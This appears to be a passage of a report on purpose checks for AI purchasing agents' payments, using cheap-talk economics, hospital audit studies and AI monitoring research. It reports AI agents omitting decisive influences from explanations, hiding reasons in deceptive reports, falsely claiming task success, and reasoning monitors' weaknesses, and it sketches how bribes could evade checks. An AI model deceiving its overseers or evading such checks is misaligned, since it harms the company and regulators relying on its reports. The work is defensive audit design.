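In the secret-tools study, for example, GPT-4.1's explanations omitted the instruction that made the difference to its behaviour. When instructed to maximise its survival and points, it accepted every offer of secret hints. Without that instruction, it accepted only 14%. In a separate sample of 20 offers without the instruction, it refused 18 times and mentioned fairness every time. Fairness may have been a real consideration, but the offer was equally unfair in both versions.

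| Problem | What the reasoning might contain | What else could expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate falsehood | A plan to mislead | Records that contradict the statement |
| Rationalisation | A reason that appears only after the choice | Criteria recorded beforehand, or repeated runs that reach different choices |
| Omission | The missing influence, or nothing | A rerun without the suspected influence |

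Penalties for false statements are best suited to deliberate lies. Rerunning the agent with a different fact can help with rationalisations and omissions, but it costs money and works only if someone guesses which fact to change.

### Reading the reasoning

An agent's chain of thought may show what the agent left out of the purpose statement it gave a checker. Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by adding a hint about the answer to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

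*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three models acknowledged the hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged them in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and none of its answers. The rates were 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8% and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A purpose statement resembles the final answer, so a checker who reads only the statement could miss nearly everything the reasoning would have revealed.

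But these three models are extreme cases. Overall faithfulness in the study was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet judged the reasoning and 82.6% when a combination of text matching and another model did. The two methods disagreed most, by 43 percentage points, about hints that relied on a model's tendency to please the user. A company's automatic checker will have the same difficulty determining whether the reasoning discloses an influence.

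Models were also less open about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule. This is discouraging for detecting bribery, because a manager's remark that head office "would be happy" with a certain adviser is social pressure, and the agent may follow it without mentioning it.

#### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The bank's record is weak evidence of why an agent paid, and so is a purpose statement unless there are other records to check it against. The agent's chain of thought is useful mainly when it contains an admission.

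A rough calculation shows the difference between checking purpose statements and checking reasoning. Suppose 1% of payments are bribes, and honest agents never write anything incriminating. If agents that pay bribes admit it in 9% of purpose statements, as in the insider-trading runs with agents alone, an innocent-looking statement lowers the chance of a bribe from 1% to about 0.9%. If they admit it in 70% of their reasoning, a rate taken from the lower faithfulness score, innocent-looking reasoning lowers the chance to about 0.3%. These rates come from different tests and neither concerns real bribes, so only the comparison is useful. If the manager has told the agent only to buy advice from this firm, neither the statement nor the reasoning will reveal a bribe, and the chance stays at 1%.

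Based on these figures, a company should save its agent's reasoning and read it, at least for unusual payments. The reasoning can show which sensitive facts the agent noticed before it acted, as it did in the blackmail experiments. Software can do the first reading, so the cost is modest.

There are several reasons not to depend on it:

- **It may not be there.** Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran two Claude models without their optional extended reasoning to save money, and companies may do the same.
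- **It may belong to the wrong person.** The owner usually holds the agent's logs, and a corrupt owner can refuse to share them or delete them.
- **It produces false alarms.** An agent that writes "this firm belongs to the inspector's brother, so I should ask first" has done well, but a crude filter would flag it.
- **It may become less informative.** In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor. If admissions in the example fell from 70% to 20%, innocent-looking reasoning would lower the chance of a bribe only to about 0.8%.

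A sensible rule is to treat an agent's admission of an improper purpose in its reasoning as grounds to stop a payment, but never to approve a payment because the reasoning contains no such admission.

### Training on accepted statements

A company that runs a purpose check will collect thousands of statements marked as accepted or rejected, and it will be tempted to train its agent on them. This should work well for honest payments, because the most acceptable statement is usually an accurate one with enough detail. For a bribe, the same training would reward a good cover story, because that would pass the check when an accurate statement would not.

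Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but the bargaining study has a related result. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make more profit, without rewarding it for lying. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 points when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. In one example, where a single model learned to play both roles, the trained version made offers past the other side's limit but wrote nearly the same bland pleasantries as before, so a reviewer who read only the messages would have seen almost no change.

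Training can also improve honesty if it uses examples that reward honesty. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on examples of disclosing harmful instructions and admitting earlier dishonesty, none of which involved trading. In a second step, as each larger model wrote its own answers, a small model already trained for honesty guided it word by word. The share of all single-agent runs that ended in a sustained lie fell from 31% to 16% after the first step and to 6% after the second.

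Part of that improvement came from better behaviour rather than better reporting. After the first step, agents acting alone traded on the tip in 24% of runs, down from 35%, and filed deceptive reports in 19%. So about four in five of the agents that still traded hid the reason, compared with nine in ten before. A similar change in payment agents would mean fewer bad payments, but the purpose statements for the remaining ones would still be mostly false.

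Audits could in principle correct the incentive. Suppose an agent gets one point in training for each accepted statement and nothing for a rejected one. Auditors examine a share *a* of the accepted statements, expose each cover story they examine with probability *d*, and deduct *L* points for each one exposed. The agent gains on average from a cover story unless *L* is greater than 1/(*a* × *d*). If auditors examine 5% of statements and expose half of the false ones they see, the deduction has to exceed 40 points. For a laundered purpose, *d* may be so close to zero that no realistic deduction would be large enough, because the report exists and the price is normal.

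It would be better to score an agent that writes "the manager asked for this firm, and its owner's brother is deciding our permit" at least as highly as one whose payment goes through, even though the checker will probably block the first agent's payment. The company also needs such cases in its training data. It can create them by planting facts in test purchases and scoring whether the agent mentions them. That would reward accuracy directly, at least for the facts the company thought to plant.

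## A purpose check for a purchasing agent, worked through

The design in this section is illustrative, as are any figures without a named source. It assumes a company whose purchasing agent makes 100,000 payments a year. The checker is a program backed by a compliance officer, who answers to head office and has no stake in the payments.

### The statement and the procedure

Before each payment, the agent fills in five fields. For an ordinary $8,000 fee connected with the new depot, they might read:

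| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Survey of warehouse rents within ten miles of the depot |
| Benefit expected | Lets the property team choose between leasing and buying by 1 March |
| Contract or claim relied on | Engagement letter signed on 9 January |
| Recipient's link to any pending decision | None known |
| Evidence to follow | Written report to the property team by 14 February |

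The link field covers decisions by officials, customers or anyone else whose ruling affects the company. Like Japan's declaration about North Korea and Iran, "none known" is a denial that a record can contradict. The payment then goes through five steps:

1. The program stores a time-stamped copy of the statement that neither the agent nor its manager can change.
2. It fetches the records itself. The contract comes from the legal team's archive, the payee's owners from the company register, open permits from the permit office, and past prices and payments from the company's ledger. It ignores copies that the agent supplies.
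3. It compares each field with the records that bear on it.
4. It pays if the contract and price are in order and no record contradicts the statement. If an entry is missing or vague, it holds the payment and asks the agent for more. If a record contradicts the statement, or ties the payee to somebody with a decision to make, it refers the payment to the compliance officer.
5. After the promised date, somebody checks whether the company received what it paid for.

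*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a similar sequence for catching agents' mistakes. A guardrail inspects each action before the agent takes it, then allows it, blocks it or returns a correction, such as the name of a missing parameter. If the agent runs out of retries, the system blocks the action and sends a person the full history.

Detailed corrections help an agent that has made a mistake, but they would also help an agent cover up a bribe. If the program reports that the engagement letter is missing, somebody can write one. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026), another experimental checker, doesn't show the agent its internal reasoning when it blocks an action. A purpose check could tell the agent which field is empty but not which record contradicts the stated purpose. It should also keep every draft, because the officer should see when a purpose changes from "permit support" to "market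 advice" after a hold.

### Five payments

| Payment | Result | Record that decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest fee for the rent survey | Paid | Contract, earlier prices and, later, the report |
| Bribe described as building repairs | Referred and stopped | Lease file |
| Fee to the inspector's brother | Referred, if anyone has recorded the family tie | Inspector's declaration of interests |
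| Bribe split into ten small fees | First fee paid, second referred | Ledger |
| Fee that passes through a second agent | Paid | None |

The program lets the honest fee through immediately. No record confirms the expected benefit, but the program can't refer a payment for that reason alone, because most purchases lack such a record.

The second payment sends $8,000 to a building firm for "repairs to the depot's loading doors", but the firm will hand the money to the inspector. The manager and the firm wrote a contract for the repairs, so there is one in the archive. But the lease file shows that the company doesn't get the keys until April, so the program refers the payment, and the landlord tells the officer that nobody has touched the doors. A more careful briber would have given the purpose as "advice on loading doors", so there would be no repair work to inspect.

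The third is the permit example. The contract is genuine and the price is normal. A company register can identify the firm's owner but not his brothers. The program therefore needs a second record, such as the interests the inspector declared to the permit office. If the inspector declared nothing and the brothers have different surnames, the payment goes through.

If the program finds the tie, the officer still can't tell whether the fee is a bribe, but may not need to. The company could hire another adviser, wait until after the ruling, or ask the permit office to assign a different inspector. Each option would remove most of the value of a bribe and cause an honest company little trouble. A manager who rejects all three without a good reason has given the officer better evidence than anything in the statement.

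For the fourth payment, suppose the program saves effort by fetching full records only for payments of $1,000 or more. The manager splits the $8,000 into ten weekly fees of $800 for "document translation". If the threshold applies to the total a payee has received over 90 days, the second fee brings that total to $1,600 and triggers the full check. The program requests the translated documents, and because there are none, the company loses only the first $800 instead of $8,000.

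Ten fees to ten different people would stay under the threshold. The company could also add up payments by owner, bank account and project, and ten new translators on one project would look odd. But most projects involve small purchases from many suppliers, so a strict rule on project totals would flag many legitimate projects.

#### A second agent that knows only the innocent part

The fifth payment passes the check because each of two organisations has only some of the facts. The company's agent pays a research agency $20,000 for a study of the local market, and the agency's AI agent buys parts of the study from smaller firms. The manager sends the agency a list of suggested local firms that names only the brother's firm. The agency's agent pays that firm $8,000 for a chapter on rents.

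Both purpose statements are true. The research agency has no connection with the permit, and its agent has no information about it. The agent's "none known" is therefore sincere, and even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would contain nothing incriminating. The company's checker has the list of permits but no record of the $8,000. The agency's checker has that record, but no reason to look up the permit.

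To catch this, the company's contract with the agency would have to make the agency name any firms it plans to pay with the company's money. The company's checker could then compare those names with its own permits before the agency pays. The same duty would have to apply to the smaller firms, or the brother could be paid one step further down the chain. Agencies may regard their suppliers as a trade secret, so the names should go only to the checker, not to the purchasing team.

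The same gap can appear within a single company that splits a job among several agents. It is easier to close there because one checker can read all the project's instructions and payments together. Checking each agent's statement separately would miss what the manager told the first agent in the chain.

### Grading the evidence of delivery

The later audit shouldn't rely on the agent's word. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that report finishing a task when the records show they haven't. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, these false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. On another benchmark, the rate of false success was 44% to 52% where only the agent controlled the actions, but 3% where an independent process could verify them.

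Language models that judged the agents' transcripts often mistook failed actions for successful ones, because agents write just as confidently after a failure. An auditor who wants to know whether a report arrived should therefore check for the report itself instead of relying on the transcript.

*RAILS* ranks such evidence in six grades. Applied to the rent survey, they might look like this:

| Grade | Source | Example for the rent survey |
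| --- | --- | --- |
| SELF | The agent's unverified word | "Report received" |
| SIGN | A note the agent has signed | The same words, now traceable to the agent |
| WIT | A third-party witness | A signed note from an outside surveyor who was there when the adviser presented it |
| REC | An outside system with no interest in the deal | A courier's signed delivery receipt |
| ATT | A secured computer that certifies what it ran | Certified log of the file's arrival |
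| PROOF | A mathematical proof of correctness | Not available for advice |

Neither the witness grade (WIT) nor the receipt grade (REC) outranks the other, because a witness saw something happen and a receipt shows that a system processed something. The buyer sets a minimum grade in advance, and no settlement can rest on weaker evidence. The settlement stays provisional and must be reversible until the time for appeals has passed. A company that has to pay an adviser in advance could put the fee in escrow on similar terms, though an honest adviser would then wait longer for the money.

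Evidence passed along a chain gets the lowest grade of any link in it. In the fifth payment, a witnessed report would count as SELF if the agency's agent only summarized it. The company therefore has a reason to ask for the original, which would name the brother's firm.

However, a good grade doesn't rule out bribery, since the brother's firm may deliver everything it promised. *RAILS* also assumes that verifiers honestly declare what evidence they relied on, which is doubtful when they are employees whose manager arranged the deal.

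### When a statement carries information

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what a receiver can learn from a sender who has an interest in the receiver's decision. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then acts in a way that affects them both. Such a message is now usually called cheap talk, because lying carries no penalty and nobody can verify what the sender claims. In the model, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better the closer the two parties' preferences are.

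A numerical example shows why the message becomes vague. Suppose advice is worth between $0 and $10,000, with every value equally likely, and only the agent knows the value. The owner wants to pay exactly what the advice is worth, while the agent is set up to favour paying suppliers $1,000 more than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the fee and its preferred fee. If the owner believed exact figures, the agent would add $1,000 to all of them, so the owner can't believe them.

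The agent can still credibly report whether the value is above or below a boundary, where

boundary = $5,000 − 2 × (the extra amount the agent wants to pay).

The boundary is $3,000. The owner pays the average of the range the agent reports, which is $1,500 for the lower range and $6,500 for the upper. For advice worth exactly $3,000, the agent would prefer a fee of $4,000, halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong range. If the agent wanted to pay $2,500 extra, the boundary would fall to zero and the owner would learn nothing from its message.

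According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything if both parties want the same thing, but the message carries no information if their interests are directly opposed. An honest owner whose agent has roughly the right goals is close to the first case, so a purpose statement can help that owner even with little checking. A corrupt owner wants the payment to go through whatever its purpose, and will have the agent write what an honest payer would. If nobody checks the statements, reading them makes it no easier to find 20 bribes among 100,000 payments.

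#### Statements that some payers can't make

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) analyses cases where the truth limits what a person can claim. If a purpose statement must come with a carrier's own record of a shipment, most people who shipped nothing can't make it, so the statement is informative even though the payer has a strong incentive to lie.

They also asked when a rule-maker can rely on rules that lead everyone to report truthfully. Ordinarily such rules can achieve anything that other rules can, a result known as the revelation principle. It can fail when the truth limits what people can claim. Suppose there are three payers:

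- an honest payer with a complete file;
- an honest payer who has lost an invoice but can get a duplicate and then claim a complete file;
- a briber who can claim to have lost an invoice but can't assemble a complete file.

A checker who wants truthful reports and wants to pay both honest payers has to accept "I lost an invoice", but the briber will then say the same. If the checker accepts only complete files, the careless payer gets a duplicate invoice, while the briber cannot complete the file. This stricter rule catches more bribes, but it encourages the careless payer to make the file look better than it was.

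In practice, most tests provide some evidence but not proof. In *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2019) assume that each kind of person passes a given test with some probability, and that the choice of test can depend on the claim. For some claims, one test separates true from false at least as well as every alternative, so the rule-maker can use it whatever is at stake.

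This exposes a weakness in the five-field design, where the briber picks the purpose and therefore the test. Suppose, using invented figures, that 98% of honest payers pass whichever test they face. If 80% of bribers can produce a report on "advice" but only 10% can produce a carrier's record of "goods", bribers will give "advice" as the purpose. The company needs a harder test for advice, such as an hour of questions from the property team, because a front company can buy a report more easily than it can answer questions about one.

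#### Making lies expensive

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies cases between cheap talk and claims that nobody can fake. In its model, the sender can exaggerate, but a bigger lie leaves the sender worse off. This may be because of penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying. Senders almost always claim more than the truth, and the receiver discounts what they say. Claims become more accurate as lying becomes more harmful to the sender, but the receiver still can't tell apart the senders at the top of the scale, because the best of them have no higher claim to make.

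If the program scored each statement, the highest score would therefore go to both excellent files and the best forgeries. Auditors should sample payments with that score too, even if they are tempted to skip them. An agent that candidly writes "this survey might not be much use" will also look worse than it should, because the officer expects everyone to exaggerate.

An AI agent can write a plausible report for almost nothing and may have no dislike of lying, so two of Kartik's three costs are low. The remaining deterrent is what happens to the owner. Suppose an early permit is worth $40,000, the bribe is $8,000 and forging the file costs $500. If the check blocks the bribe with probability *d* and the company then pays a penalty *L*, its expected gain is

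(1 − *d*) × $32,000 − $500 − *d* × *L*.

If the chance of being caught is 60%, a penalty above $20,500 makes the bribe unprofitable on average. A laundered purpose is harder to catch, and if the chance falls to 10%, the penalty has to exceed $283,000 to deter the bribe.

### How many flags are right

Suppose 20 of the 100,000 payments are concealed bribes. A program that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments produces 12 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. The next table varies these assumptions. In its last row, half the bribes have coherent purposes, and the program catches only 10% of those.

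| Assumptions | Bribes flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% caught, 1% false alarms | 12 | about 1,012 | 1.2% |
| 60% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 12 | about 112 | 10.7% |
| Half caught at 60% and half at 10%, 0.1% false alarms | 7 | about 107 | 6.5% |

Even the first result is better than guessing, since 1,012 payments picked at random would contain 0.2 bribes on average. But if the officer spends half an hour on each flag, finding one bribe takes 42 hours in the first row and under five in the second. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.012%, or 12 honest payments in 100,000, for half of all flags to be right at a 60% catch rate.

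Coherent purposes barely reduce the officer's workload, from 112 flags to 107, but they raise the number of missed bribes from 8 to 13. Nobody at the company would notice the increase from the queue, because missed bribes never enter it.

These results depend heavily on the assumed number of bribes. If there were 200 instead of 20, about 11% of flags would be correct even with a 1% false-alarm rate. A company can't easily find out how many bribes there are, so it should first measure the false-alarm rate by following up a sample of flags.

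### Evidence from hospital records

Hospitals have a similar problem with staff who look at patients' records without a good reason. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, studied about 4.5 million accesses from one week at the University of Michigan Health System. Asking staff to enter a reason each time would have been a large burden, so the researchers looked for the reason in other records. For example, if Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her file.

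A few simple explanations of this kind covered 90% of accesses. The researchers then inferred which staff worked together, so that Alice's appointment also explained an access by Dr Dave's nurse. This raised coverage to over 94%, but the remaining 6% would still be about 270,000 accesses a week. At the same rate, the company would have 6,000 unexplained payments a year.

Much of the coverage came from repeat accesses, which counted as explained because the same person had opened the file before. For first accesses, the simple explanations covered only about 11%. Explanations found automatically by the system, including ones based on colleagues, raised this to 73%, but they also matched more of the fake accesses the researchers had created. With one grouping of colleagues, the share of explained accesses that were real fell from about 93% to 66% when more hospital data was added.

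A payment check will probably have similar trouble with new payees. It also shouldn't accept an earlier payment to the same firm as an explanation, because one successful bribe would then explain all later bribes to that firm. The made-up accesses paired staff and patients at random, which makes them easier to catch than a nosy doctor who picks a colleague's patient. Bribes would also be harder to catch than these random pairings, because bribers choose plausible payees.

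In *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, Fabbri and Lefevre (2013) later used diagnoses to explain more accesses, which left the compliance officer fewer to review by hand. The company could divide the work the same way. If a purchase order and a delivery record already explain a payment, nobody needs to read its purpose statement, and the officer can concentrate on the remaining payments.

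Software can also look for unusual patterns. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes work by Menon and colleagues, who compared each user's accesses with those of similar users. The company could likewise compare what its depots pay for similar services. But the researchers' method left out context such as the time of day, and the permit fee looks suspicious because of its date.

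A hospital in Buenos Aires required staff to give a reason when they opened a patient's record outside its access rules. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, analysed 20.5 million accesses over a year, of which 15% needed such a reason. Of the reasons that staff typed in their own words, 52% were nonsense or unclear acronyms. Staff used the free-text box less as the year went on, and the researchers suspect that many switched to "patient under my care", which took two clicks and which nobody verified.

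The typed reasons still showed the hospital legitimate work that the rules did not cover, such as access by nutrition staff and access for billing, and it planned to add these cases to the rules. A company could likewise use its agent's statements to learn which honest payments its rules keep flagging.

### Automated checkers in 2026

Researchers have tested programs that compare an agent's actions with its task, though not on bribery. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents one that looks for the origin of each proposed action. It checks whether the agent chose a suitable tool, whether every value it entered came from the request or earlier results, and whether the request had only one reasonable reading. If a user tells the agent to request $30 from Daniel and it is about to send him $30 instead, the first check catches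 the error.

They compared this with simply asking a language model to judge the action, averaging over 11 models:

| Measure | Language model as judge | Tracing the action's origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors on misaligned runs, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Errors on misaligned runs, WorkBench | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Interventions in successful tasks, WorkBench | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The improvement is large, but a program that interrupted 13% of payments would stop about 13,000 a year. The 13% only approximates a false-alarm rate, because an agent can complete a task by a lucky guess when it should have asked a question, and one task may involve several actions. The method also catches only misunderstandings, so, like a mandate, it would allow a bribe that the manager had ordered.

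Anthropic's checker for its coding agent, Claude Code, has a much lower false-alarm rate. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's own results, in which the checker had a 0.4% false-alarm rate in real use and missed 17% of the agent's overeager actions. If a payment checker did equally well, about 17 of its 417 flags would be right. But it would probably catch a smaller share of bribes, because "overeager" means that the agent did more than its user wanted, and a bribe that the user ordered doesn't fit that description.

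*StepGuard* analyses 575 mistakes, of which 307 were false alarms and 268 were misses. Of the false alarms, 43.6% were harmless uses of a sensitive tool, and another 25.7% involved suspicious material that the agent had handled safely. A payment tool is always sensitive, so the first kind could be common in purchasing. The misses were more varied. To catch many of them, the checker would have had to connect intent, authorisation and consequences over several steps, as in the payment through a second agent.

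### Tired reviewers, privacy and delay

The arithmetic above assumes the officer recognises a bribe when the program flags one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That might only mean most requests are safe. But in the company's study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers disguised a dangerous command as a routine request in each session. People caught it 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. The automatic checker caught it 89% of the time.

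Anthropic sells the checker, and the testers were programmers who wanted to finish their work, so compliance officers may behave differently. Still, an officer who did no better than those testers would stop fewer than two of the 12 flagged bribes. With 1% false alarms, only one in every 84 flags would be a bribe, and the officer could get into the habit of clicking "approve".

Reducing false alarms would help most. The company could also add test bribes to the queue and tell the officer that it does so. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, 20 test bribes would bring the yearly total to about 132 flags, of which 32, or about one in four, would be real or test bribes.

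The check also needs sensitive information about people who may have done nothing wrong, such as a list of inspectors' relatives. The permit office could keep that list and answer only "match" or "no match", so the company sees a name only when there is something to investigate. The stored statements would tempt thieves, as with grants, and the company may have to keep them for years in case of an investigation.

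Delay should be a smaller problem than it was for grants, where every request waited for a reviewer. Most of the purchasing agent's payments would go out immediately, and at a 1% false alarm rate, the officer would have about four to review each working day. A held payment can still hurt a small supplier or stop a delivery that the company needs that afternoon.

For urgent cases, the company could let a manager release a held payment in their own name, with an audit the next day. The Buenos Aires hospital planned something similar for emergencies. Every release has to be audited, because a manager with a permit ruling due on Friday could use one to pay a bribe. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied a hospital whose staff could open records by invoking an exception, and found that they did so too often for it to be an exception. The log was too large, and the recorded reasons too uninformative,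 to audit for misuse.
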